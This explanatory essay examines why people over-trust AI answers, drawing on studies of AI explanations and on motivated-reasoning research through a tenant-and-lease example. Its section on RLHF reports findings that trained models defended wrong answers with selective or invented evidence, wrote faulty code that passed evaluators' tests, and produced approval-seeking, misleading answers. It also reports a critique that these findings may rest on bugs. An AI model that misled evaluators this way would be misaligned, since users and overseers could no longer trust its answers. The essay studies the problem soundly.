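An explanation can show the user what to check, or it can just give her more reasons to agree. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with simulated AI advice. Explanations reduced their acceptance of wrong advice when the explanations made that advice easy to check.

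A language model's explanation often does not make its answer easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues report a large experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Explanations also led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and to rate the answers more highly. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contained an inconsistency. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

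Irons and colleagues compared three kinds of support by asking 162 people to judge 15 extracted answers each, about 30 per cent of which were wrong. The first group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model.

Irons and colleagues give the average share of answers that each group accepted (a) and the average share that each group judged correctly (c). From these one can estimate how often people accepted a wrong answer. If 30 per cent of the answers are wrong and f is the share of those that people accept, then

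a − c = 0.3f − 0.3(1 − f), so f = 0.5 + (a − c)/0.6.

| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted (a) | Answers judged correctly (c) | Wrong answers accepted (f, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% |

People with the written explanations were the fastest, and they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy hardly reflects this, because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. The differences in overall accuracy between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer, the last column matters more than overall accuracy.

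The retrieved paragraphs saved time without this drawback, but they made people somewhat too ready to reject right answers. They may also be less suitable for complicated questions. When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over those with the paragraphs could have been due to chance. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, the kind of support made no detectable difference to accuracy.

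The design made the written explanations especially persuasive. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. Participants in this group could not open the article to check the answer themselves. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a one-sided defence replaces the source. Explanations that gave reasons for and against each answer, or quoted the relevant sentence, might do less harm.

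Many chatbots now also show the reasoning that leads to an answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people notice when an AI system lacks an important fact. Its 752 participants acted as hiring managers and judged candidates from ratings of their education and experience. Participants made a first decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. The recommendation came with no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning, depending on the participant's group.

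In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality fit, which counted more towards the right decision than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. In these rounds, participants who saw no reasoning from the AI agreed with it 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent for those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent for those who saw long reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning.

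The loss of two or three points is modest, and participants still used what they knew. But the AI had never seen the rating, so its displayed reasoning gave them no good reason to set that rating aside. In the first half, when participants and the AI had the same information, the reasoning also raised agreement, and Chen and colleagues report small gains in accuracy. The reasoning seems to have made people more inclined to agree in general, which helps when the AI is the better judge and hurts when the person knows something it does not. If the tenant remembers her landlord mentioning a fee, a page of confident reasoning about standard leases might lead her to dismiss that memory.

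Chen and colleagues measured agreement rather than checking, since participants had nothing to look up. They also paid participants for each correct decision, so nobody had reason to hope that a particular candidate was the right one.

### Training that makes errors convincing

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that score well. If the raters overlook an error, the answer containing it can score as well as a correct one. Training may therefore favour errors that people are bad at noticing, even if nobody intends this. (It can also favour answers that agree with the user, which is a different problem.)

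Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this effect. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. Evaluators then judged each model's output from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. For the questions about passages, they saw the model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They earned more for correct judgements, so they had no financial reason to want the model to be right.

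After the models were trained, the evaluators approved more of their output, although it was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent for one version of the question-answering model, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent for another version, trained on general ratings of chatbot answers. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models were better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test the evaluators wrote.

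These results now look much less secure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and gave the models unusual opportunities to score well without doing the task, which may explain a significant portion of the findings. When they fixed the bugs in one of the three set-ups and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. But Wen and colleagues' percentages are a poor guide to how strongly ordinary training has this effect.

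*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence that training can raise approval while making answers less honest. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80 per cent. In a test set about products for sale, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. This comparison does not show whether people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the effect that Wen and colleagues claimed to have found.

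## How wanting a conclusion changes reasoning

The tenant's friend, who has nothing at stake, could also miss the mistake about clause 14, but the tenant hopes the answer is yes. Psychologists studied the effects of such hopes long before chatbots existed. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed their experiments and proposed an account of how wishes affect reasoning. Psychologists still dispute parts of that account.

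### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Kunda uses "motivation" to mean any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning turns out. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. The tenant has both goals because she wants to move out and to avoid a $2,000 penalty.

Experimenters create an accuracy goal by giving people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any conclusion more attractive, for example by telling them that they will have to justify their judgements to others. In the experiments Kunda reviews, people with such goals relied less on first impressions and, when judging essays, less on ethnic stereotypes. Philip Tetlock found that people judged better if they learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements, but not if they learned this afterwards,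 even though they had yet to decide. An accuracy goal therefore seems to affect how people take in evidence. If the same is true of chatbot answers, a tenant who thinks of the penalty only after reading the yes may not judge the answer much better unless she rereads it.

Wanting to be right doesn't help people who lack a better method, and it can make their judgments worse. In one experiment, people who expected to have to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to irrelevant details about that person.

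Kunda argues that wanting to reach a particular conclusion changes which memories and rules of inference come to mind. In her experiments with Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong, people reasoned from a slanted selection of real memories. Those led to see introversion as desirable recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster, than those led to see extraversion as desirable.

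People can want both an accurate answer and a particular answer, and then they may take more care and still be biased. Berscheid and colleagues (1976) showed participants a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. Participants paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them. They also liked that person better than the other two, and the extra attention did not account for this. A tenant who reads clause 14 closely because a lot of money is at stake could still read it too favourably.

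### The need for a justification

In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to construct a case for it that "would persuade a dispassionate observer". They accept the conclusion only if they succeed, so they cannot believe whatever they like.

Kunda's evidence for this limit is that wishes tend to shift beliefs without overturning them. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) got people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable, which gave them a motive to believe it was. These people still rated the task at only 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, up from about −0.45. In another experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech opposed it less than others did, but they still opposed it. Kunda infers that people consult their existing beliefs, and that these limit how far their attitudes shift. She calls this evidence indirect because the researchers saw only the final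 attitudes, not the search that produced them.

A fluent AI answer could weaken this limit by supplying a ready-made argument, though this is an inference from Kunda's account, which predates chatbots. Without a chatbot, the tenant would have to argue from what she knows, perhaps that leases usually allow notice and that her landlord seems easygoing. She could probably see that this would convince nobody. The chatbot gives her a clause number, a notice period and an explanation, which is roughly what a dispassionate observer would ask for. Because the argument came from the chatbot, she also has less reason to suspect that she made it up to suit herself.

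Jettinghoff's doctoral dissertation, *Believe What You Will* (2025), reports four studies in which people were willing to treat anecdotes, or the opinion of a single non-expert, as evidence when these favoured a conclusion they preferred. People may well treat a confident AI answer the same way when it supports what they want to believe.

But a chatbot can argue equally well for a no, and Kunda notes that people often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. Its explanations therefore favour the tenant's wishes only if she examines a yes less closely than a no, or keeps asking until she gets a yes. They are also much less persuasive once she has read a lease that plainly contradicts them. The inference is most plausible when a user knows little about the subject and consults no other source.

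### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people who want a claim to be true ask "Can I believe this?" and settle for some supporting evidence. People who want it to be false ask "Must I believe this?" and can reject it over a single flaw in the evidence.

Most claims have something in their favour and something against them, so whether a person looks for support or for objections can decide whether they accept a claim. Suppose five considerations bear on a claim, each equally likely to count for or against it. Of the 32 possible combinations, someone who accepts the claim if anything supports it will accept it in 31, while someone who rejects it if anything counts against it will accept it in one. Few people are that extreme, but the example shows how two people could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either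 of them inventing anything.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) tested whether people respond differently to welcome and unwelcome medical results. The psychologist Dan Gilbert describes their experiment on Decision Science News. People used a strip of paper to test themselves for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had made up. Some were told that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The people with bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

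Ditto and Lopez's experiment resembles judging an AI answer, because a device gave a result and the user had to decide when to believe it. They varied what people hoped to see but kept the device and its output the same, so general trust in devices cannot explain the difference between the groups. Expectation might explain it, because the bad result probably surprised people who thought they were healthy.

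Repeating the test is also a weak form of checking. If the strips were faulty, a second one could easily be wrong in the same way. Similarly, a chatbot that has misread a lease may misread it again when the tenant repeats her question. A user who asks again after an unwelcome answer may feel that she has been thorough without having compared the answer with anything else.

A wish can also affect where people look for evidence. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, studied this with a logic puzzle that only about a fifth of people usually solve. People see a rule and four cards, and have to pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule.

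In the first study, 44 students at Cornell University answered a questionnaire about their emotional lability, meaning how strong and changeable their emotions are. The questions sorted nearly everyone clearly into a high or a low group. Each student then used cards to test a rule about a sample of monks and rabbis. Some tested the rule that everyone in the sample with low lability had died early, and others tested the rule that everyone with high lability had died early. Each card represented one man, with his lability on one side and the timing of his death on the other. The correct choices for the rule about low lability are as follows.

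| Visible side | What the hidden side could reveal | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Low lability | A late death, which would refute the rule | Yes |
| High lability | Nothing that would refute the rule, which does not cover this man | No |
| Early death | Nothing that would refute the rule, whichever group he was in | No |
| Late death | Low lability, which would refute the rule | Yes |

Almost everyone picks the first card, but most people overlook the last one. Of the 24 students who tested a rule that implied an early death for their own group, 11 (46 per cent) chose the right two cards. Of the 20 who tested a rule about the other group, two (10 per cent) did. The difference came from the last card, which students were much more likely to turn over when the rule threatened their own group.

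The second study used stereotypes that the students themselves had supplied, such as "All women are bad drivers". This time, 80 students could turn over as many cards as they thought necessary. Of those who tested a negative stereotype about their own group, 52 per cent chose correctly, compared with 16 per cent of the rest. Students who tested a flattering stereotype about their own group did no better than others, which suggests that greater familiarity with stereotypes about one's own group does not explain the difference.

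Dawson and colleagues varied whether the students had reason to want a rule to be false. They did not measure how likely the students thought the rule was to be false, and they cite other experiments in which people did somewhat better with rules they already believed or suspected were false. The groups were also small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Wanting to be right helps much less on this puzzle. In earlier experiments, people offered money for the right answer tried hard but mostly failed. This fits Kunda's observation that this goal does not help people who lack a better method. The threatened students had no better method either, but according to Dawson and colleagues, they were thinking something like "this can't be right", which happened to lead them to the card that could prove the claim wrong. The researchers do not expect such students to do better on a version with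 letters and numbers.

A similar difference could affect how the tenant reads her lease. She may stop at the notice period in clause 14 if the chatbot says yes, but look for exceptions if it says no. That kind of search would also reveal a mistaken yes.

It is less clear that people are unusually careless with answers they want. In the second study, two of the 14 students given a flattering stereotype about their own group chose correctly, as did two of the 10 given a flattering stereotype about another group. Wanting the rule to be true made no detectable difference, but the groups were tiny and performance had little room to get worse. If this holds more generally, the tenant may check a welcome answer about as badly as her indifferent friend would, and check better only when the answer is unwelcome. She would still catch fewer errors in welcome answers than in unwelcome ones.

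People can be strict with unwelcome claims and still come to believe them. Dawson and colleagues report that people disinclined to accept a claim usually do accept it if careful scrutiny shows that the evidence is solid. For example, a tenant who searches her lease for a way out and finds none will probably accept that she has to stay.

### Whether people notice the bias

Kunda thinks that people do not notice the effect of their wishes. They can point to evidence for their conclusion, but do not realise that they would have recalled different evidence if they had wanted a different one. She adopts the term "illusion of objectivity" for this. Other research partly supports her. People tend to deny that wishful thinking influences them, and even those who admit to past biases deny that their present beliefs are biased.

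Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, argue that beliefs with moral value are an exception. They count a belief as biased if a person holds it partly because of costs or benefits unrelated to whether it is true. In their first two studies, they asked 122 and 225 adults how much evidence they thought they had for propositions such as that God exists or that people ultimately get what they deserve, and how morally good it was to believe each one. Moral value predicted what people believed, and how justified they felt in believing it, even after accounting for their own assessment of the evidence. Some people therefore held beliefs for which, by their own account, they lacked evidence.

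In three further studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo gave people a moral reason to favour a conclusion. Participants' reports of their own bias reflected whether they had been biased, and they approved of being biased in this way. They also saw no more of this bias in others than in themselves, although people usually see more bias in others.

Cusimano and Lombrozo had earlier studied how people judge the beliefs of others. Their paper *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports that people require less evidence for a morally beneficial belief than for a morally risky one. If a friend may have committed a crime, for example, many people think one should need less evidence to believe he is innocent than to believe he is guilty. This is the difference between Gilovich's two questions, but here people defend it as what loyalty requires.

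The tenant wants to move, which is a practical hope rather than a moral one, and Cusimano and Lombrozo expected people to reject practical advantage alone as a reason for believing something. Their results apply more directly to a man who asks a chatbot whether his brother has a credible explanation for some missing money. He may knowingly accept a yes on little evidence and think better of himself for it.

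Jettinghoff found that many participants approved of letting social and emotional goals, as well as moral ones, influence what they believed about matters of fact. Only those who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias. Jettinghoff measured approval instead of assigning it, so participants who approved may have differed in other ways from those who disapproved. Even participants who said that only evidence should count were more willing to treat favourable anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral motive.

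Whether people notice their own bias affects how one might correct it. A tenant who thinks she is being objective may reread her lease if a friend points out that she looked only for the answer she wanted. A man who knows he is giving his brother the benefit of the doubt may simply agree when a friend tells him so.

### Why people reason this way

One explanation is that people find it comforting to believe what they want to be true. It draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which originally held that contradictory thoughts are unpleasant and that people change one of them to get relief. In the later, narrower version that Kunda describes, the discomfort arises when people freely do something with foreseeable bad consequences, because this threatens their view of themselves as decent and intelligent. Two findings support this version. People change their attitudes only if they feel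 tense and cannot blame the tension on something else, and they stop doing so if they have another way to feel good about themselves. The tenant has already found another flat, so she may feel foolish as well as disappointed if she cannot leave the first one, and she avoids both feelings by believing the chatbot's yes.

Another view is that people deceive themselves to persuade others. Someone who believes a convenient story does not have to pretend, so they are more convincing. Cusimano and Lombrozo cite an experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) in which people were better at deceiving others once they had deceived themselves. If the tenant believes that clause 14 lets her leave, she may argue more effectively with her landlord.

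The online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes a case that fits this explanation. Someone promises to pick up their partner at six but gets absorbed in a conversation and stays for another couple of hours. If they can convince themselves that this was justified, they will find it easier to convince their partner. But the essay rejects persuasion as a general explanation because it often fails to predict how people behave. For example, someone who stays up late playing a video game and decides that he won't be tired tomorrow has nobody else to persuade. Even when there is someone else to persuade, apologizing often works better than making an excuse.

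Another explanation is that motivated reasoning is a by-product of ordinary learning from reward and need not have any benefit of its own. Brains learn to repeat actions that lead to reward. If they select thoughts in a similar way, they will tend to return to thoughts that feel good and drop those that feel bad. Someone who worries about a penalty, for example, can feel better at once by not thinking about it. People unlearn this habit only when a mistake has clear and prompt consequences, which is rare on complicated questions. Supporters of this view argue that evolution did not remove the tendency because a brain that learned this way could not easily avoid it.

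One objection is that people are also overoptimistic when nothing seems to reward them for it, as when a gambler overrates his lottery ticket. Supporters can reply that the pleasant thought is itself the reward. But then their explanation is hard to distinguish from the one based on comfort, except that it also covers how the habit forms.

When people are most likely to accept AI answers wishfully should depend on which of the three explanations is right. If the motive is comfort, the risk should be greatest when the unwelcome answer would make the user feel foolish. If it is persuasion, the risk should rise when the user has to convince someone else, such as a landlord. If the cause is reward learning, the risk should be greatest when users discover mistakes late or never, as often happens with chatbot answers. The blank test strip fits comfort and reward learning about equally well, but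 it fits persuasion less easily because people reading their own results had no obvious audience to convince.

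## Telling desire apart from prior belief

The tenant may trust a yes more than a no without any wishful thinking. People often expect what they hope for, and an answer that fits a reasonable expectation is more likely to be right than one that contradicts it.

Suppose that before asking a chatbot, a tenant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her lease allows her to leave early, because her previous leases did. Suppose too that the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each combination of what the lease allows and what the chatbot answers.

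| | The chatbot answers yes | The chatbot answers no |
|---|---|---|
| The lease allows exit | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| The lease does not | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 |

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, a yes should leave her about 90 per cent sure that she can leave (0.56/0.62), while a no should leave her only about 63 per cent sure that she can't (0.24/0.38). So she should doubt a no more than a yes even if she doesn't care where she lives.

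Her opinion of the chatbot should change too. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time and that it answers at random. If it answers yes, she should raise the probability that it is right 80 per cent of the time from 50 to 55 per cent, and if it answers no, she should lower it to 43 per cent. So people can reasonably think better of a source because it agrees with them.

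Suppose her landlord also thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she can leave early, but hopes the answer is no. If both reason correctly, they will end up equally sure after the same answer. If a no leaves each of them only 55 per cent sure that she has to stay, both have given too much weight to their earlier opinion. This is confirmation bias, which leads people to favour information that fits what they already believe, whether or not they want it to be true. Desirability bias would instead leave the tenant less convinced by the no than the landlord is, because it leads people to give more credence to information they want to be true.

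### The objection to earlier experiments

Few experiments include anyone like the landlord. Many compare political opponents, who differ in their beliefs as well as their desires. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 such experiments with more than 18,000 participants. On average, people treated information more favourably when it suited their politics (r = 0.245), and the effect was about the same size for liberals and conservatives.

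Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard designs often cannot show that desire causes this difference. In one, researchers describe the same methods as having led to a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a party that the participant supports or opposes. Participants are assigned a version at random, so the groups start out alike, but the versions differ both in how welcome the information is and in how well it fits participants' beliefs or whether they trust its source.

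*The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) applies this objection to several well-known results. In one experiment, people who could interpret figures about skin cream did worse when the same figures were presented as being about gun control and challenged their views. They may have wanted the figures to be wrong, but people also find it hard to judge an argument whose conclusion they disbelieve when nobody cares about the subject, such as whether mice are insects. In another experiment, liberals and conservatives disagreed about whether protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, and their answers depended on whether they were told the protest was against abortion or for gay rights. They may have relied on what they already believed about such protesters.

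Druckman and McGrath reach a similar conclusion about climate change in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They argue that the evidence for motivated reasoning is equally consistent with people wanting accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

The objection leaves open whether desire affected any of these results, and the answer affects how to help the tenant. If her 70 per cent comes from a mistaken idea about leases, explaining how leases usually work may be enough. But if she trusts the yes because she wants to move, she may accept the explanation and still not read clause 14.

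### Replies to the objection

Keith Stanovich defends the political experiments by arguing that the beliefs people bring to them may themselves come from wishes. The tenant, for example, might have arrived at 70 per cent by remembering the leases that let her leave and forgetting the one that didn't. Williams answers that Stanovich may be right, but that the experiments cannot show it because they start after people have formed those beliefs. People can also acquire false beliefs by trusting misleading sources, without wanting the beliefs to be true.

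Celniker and Ditto tested this more directly in *Of preferences and priors* (2024), using four studies with 4,010 participants. They measured both what people wanted and what they believed, for example whether someone supported a policy and whether they thought it worked. Participants then judged the quality of a study on the subject. Some judged it before learning its results, providing a benchmark unaffected by whether the results were welcome. Among those who knew the results, preferences and prior beliefs independently biased judgements.

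This is better evidence than a comparison of liberals with conservatives, but still indirect, because the researchers measured preferences instead of assigning them. Rating scales measure beliefs only roughly. If two people both rate a policy as fairly effective, the one who supports it may be slightly more convinced that it works, and researchers could mistake that extra conviction for desire.

Reasoning that follows Bayes' rule may still be biased. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that relying on earlier beliefs is sensible only if people formed them sensibly. They also describe a rival standard, that people should judge the quality of evidence without regard to its conclusion. By that standard, a reviewer who thinks worse of a study's methods after learning its results is biased even if her reasoning follows Bayes' rule.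 Experiments cannot settle which standard people ought to follow, though they can show which one people do follow.

Williams thinks that desire does affect political reasoning. He argues that researchers should ask which theory explains the most findings most simply, since someone inventive enough can explain almost any single result by attributing suitable beliefs to the participants. In his theory, party supporters reason like press secretaries, whose job is to defend a client. They may want to reach a conclusion even if it distresses them, which would explain why they are often biased towards unpleasant beliefs, such as that the country is in decline under the other party.

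### Hoping for one winner and expecting another

Researchers could separate hopes from expectations in the 2016 American presidential election because many people who wanted Donald Trump to win expected Hillary Clinton to. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) asked 900 people whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win. Of the 811 who remained after exclusions, about half expected their preferred candidate to win. The other 405 expected the opponent to win, including 314 who wanted Trump but expected Clinton.

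Everyone then read a short passage about national polls, randomly chosen to point to a win for Clinton or Trump, and said again who they expected to win. For someone who wanted Trump to win but expected Clinton to, desirability bias would make polls favouring Trump more persuasive because they were welcome, while confirmation bias would make polls favouring Clinton more persuasive because they were expected.

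People shifted their expectations further towards polls that favoured the candidate they wanted. They also shifted further when the polls contradicted their expectations, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. This may be partly because participants gave their expectations on a scale with fixed ends, so someone already almost certain that Clinton would win had little room to become more certain.

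To allow for this, the researchers looked separately at the 370 people who had been less confident at the start. The median shift was 3.08 points on a 100-point scale for welcome polls and 0.71 for unwelcome ones. Whether the polls matched expectations made little difference, with medians of 1.78 points when they did and 2.01 when they did not. Tappin and colleagues note that Eil and Rao's earlier experiment on people's views of themselves also found a clear effect of desirability and little confirmation bias.

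An election is a good subject for such a study because few people would rather have their prediction come true than have their candidate win. On other subjects, people may want to be right. In a study of climate change that Tappin and colleagues discuss, strong believers in man-made warming revised their views more when told that temperatures would rise faster than they had expected. That looks like confirmation bias, but a climate activist may also welcome the bad news because it vindicates years of work.

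The poll study does not settle the matter, since the researchers could not assign people a favourite candidate. Trump's supporters may have thought that pollsters leaned towards Clinton. A poll showing Trump ahead despite that lean would then be strong evidence to them, and they would have reason to shift their beliefs further towards it without any wishful thinking. The study also measured how far people changed their minds, not how they looked for or examined evidence, so confirmation bias could still affect whether someone checks an answer.

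### Messages that carry no evidence

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided the problem of trust in particular sources by giving people messages from which they could reasonably infer nothing. Nearly 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question, they gave a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. This message came from a randomly chosen source, either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants estimated how likely it was that the source was True News, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

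The tenant could take part in the same way, by saying that the penalty for leaving early is as likely to be above $2,000 as below it. If she then reads that it is below $2,000, she has no reason to think the source truthful or untruthful, because by her own estimate a truthful source and an untruthful one were equally likely to send that message. If she trusts it more than she would trust the opposite message, her expectations cannot be the reason.

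Thaler describes this with a version of Bayes' rule that has one extra term:

log odds(true | message) = log odds(true) + log[Pr(message | true) / Pr(message | false)] + φm.

Here, m is how much the person would prefer the message to be true rather than false, and φ is how strongly such preferences affect her. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a φ of zero. The design makes the middle term zero, so any difference in how she judges welcome and unwelcome messages must come from the last term. The design also rules out confirmation bias, because neither message fits her earlier belief better than the other.

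On political topics, participants rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not (standard error 0.6 points). The difference appeared on eight of the nine topics. Ratings for neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and a plan registered in advance, and the main results held. Participants' first guesses on political topics tended to be wrong in the direction that suited their politics, so they trusted the false messages on those topics more than the true ones.

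A difference of 9 points is small compared with the effect prior belief can have. If the ratings were spread evenly around 50 per cent, at 54.5 and 45.5, participants treated a welcome message as if it were 1.2 times as likely to come from True News as from Fake News. The tenant's chatbot is four times as likely to say yes if the lease allows her to leave as if it doesn't. If her hope affected her as much as these participants' politics affected them, she would be 92 per cent sure of a yes and 59 per cent sure of a no, instead of 90 and 63. Most of the gap would still come from what she believed beforehand. Her hope could be stronger or weaker than a voter's.

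### Assigning people a side

Researchers can also assign a motive at random, so that people with different motives have the same beliefs on average. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, did this and also varied the order of information. The order of evidence should not affect a Bayesian's final belief. But if learning one fact gives people a motive to read the rest differently, their final belief will depend on whether they learn that fact first or last.

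In one study, people considered real American ballot proposals. They learned which party's politicians supported a proposal either before or after reading reasons for or against it. An endorsement from their own party affected how they would vote more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. If the endorsement made people read the reasons in a partisan way, it should have had more effect when it came first, but it didn't. People seem to have treated the endorsement as evidence.

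The second study left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing for the proposal were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. The 7 per cent could come from composing an argument or from wanting to look consistent. The extra difference suggests people took in the information differently when they already knew which side they had to defend.

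Wanting to win an argument is not quite the same as hoping that something is true. Little and Nunnari also mention an experiment by Pace and colleagues that found no similar order effect when people made choices as consumers, with no one to argue against. Both results fit the view that motivated reasoning helps people persuade others.

### Doubts about wishful thinking

In 2007, the psychologists Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely. They found limited support for a general effect on judgements of likelihood. The most consistent results came from card games in which people had to predict whether a winning card would turn up. Someone with no idea which card is next might as well predict a winning one, and can do so without thinking it more likely.

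Researchers also disagree about whether people learn more from good news than from bad. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their risk of misfortunes such as serious illness, told them the average risk and asked again. People revised their estimates more when the average was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher. Critics, including Punit Shah, Adam Harris and their colleagues, argue that the design could produce this pattern without any optimism.

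An invented example shows one way this could happen. A woman thinks that the average risk of a disease is 20 per cent and that her healthy habits halve it, so she puts her own risk at 10 per cent. She then learns that the average is 15 per cent. A researcher who compares 15 with 10 will count this as bad news and expect her to raise her estimate. But the average is lower than she thought, so she should reduce her estimate to 7.5 per cent. If many participants are like her, sensible people will seem to ignore bad news.

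Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias still appeared in three tests designed to meet such criticisms. Hutmacher and colleagues regard the dispute as unresolved. They also mention a suggestion that desire may influence which evidence people look at and how closely they examine it, and may not affect the final step of revising a belief at all. If so, a study that gives everyone the same evidence and measures only their final opinions could miss much of the effect.

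Economists have tested the same idea by giving people partly reliable information about themselves or about events they have a stake in. Thaler lists three such studies that found people learned more from good news than from bad, and five that did not.

In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Thaler used the messages from True News and Fake News to test whether people are more likely to believe news just because it is pleasant. More than 1,500 people took part, and the topics included how many children survive leukaemia. Participants rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so any effect in favour of good news was very small. They rated messages that suited their party 5.3 points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, and the difference was 8.5 points for messages that flattered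 their own performance. In a separate survey, most people expected all three kinds of news to make others happier, but only the political and flattering kinds to bias them.

This result counts against the idea that people believe whatever cheers them up. Someone who asks a chatbot about child mortality out of curiosity is probably at little risk of accepting the answer wishfully. The result applies less clearly to the tenant, because her lease affects where she lives and what she pays, while leukaemia survival rates had no bearing on most participants' lives. But money alone may not be enough to bias her. Thaler cites an experiment by Barron (2020) in which people with a financial stake in the answer did not learn more from good news than from bad news.

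### Four hard cases

Desire and prior belief are easiest to confuse when a person hopes for one answer and expects another. Suppose a man expects that a mole on his arm is cancerous and hopes that it isn't. He describes it to a chatbot, which answers that it is probably cancer. His prior belief alone would lead him to accept this readily, so if he asks again, the reason may be desire, or it may be that the matter is serious. His reaction to the opposite answer would be better evidence of desire. If the chatbot tells him that the mole is harmless, his prior belief and the danger of missing a cancer both give him reason to see a doctor, so neither can explain it if he is so relieved that he doesn't go.

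A student hopes that her experiment has worked but gives it only a 30 per cent chance. An AI system that is right 80 per cent of the time examines her data and concludes that it has worked. She should now be about 63 per cent sure. If she writes it up as settled, she has gone further than the evidence allows. Confirmation bias would have pushed her the other way, towards her earlier belief that the experiment had probably failed. Either desire or automation bias could be the reason. To tell them apart, one would have to see whether she also treats an equally surprising AI answer as settled when she has no stake in it.

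A 60-year-old manager believes that older people are slow to learn new software, but wishes they weren't. When an AI system predicts that an older colleague will need extra training, he accepts the prediction without looking at her record. This is selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. His belief is enough to explain why he accepted the prediction, and he would have preferred the opposite answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which agreeing with an AI system's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less closely. That finding also concerns agreement rather than desire, since people can agree with a conclusion they dislike.

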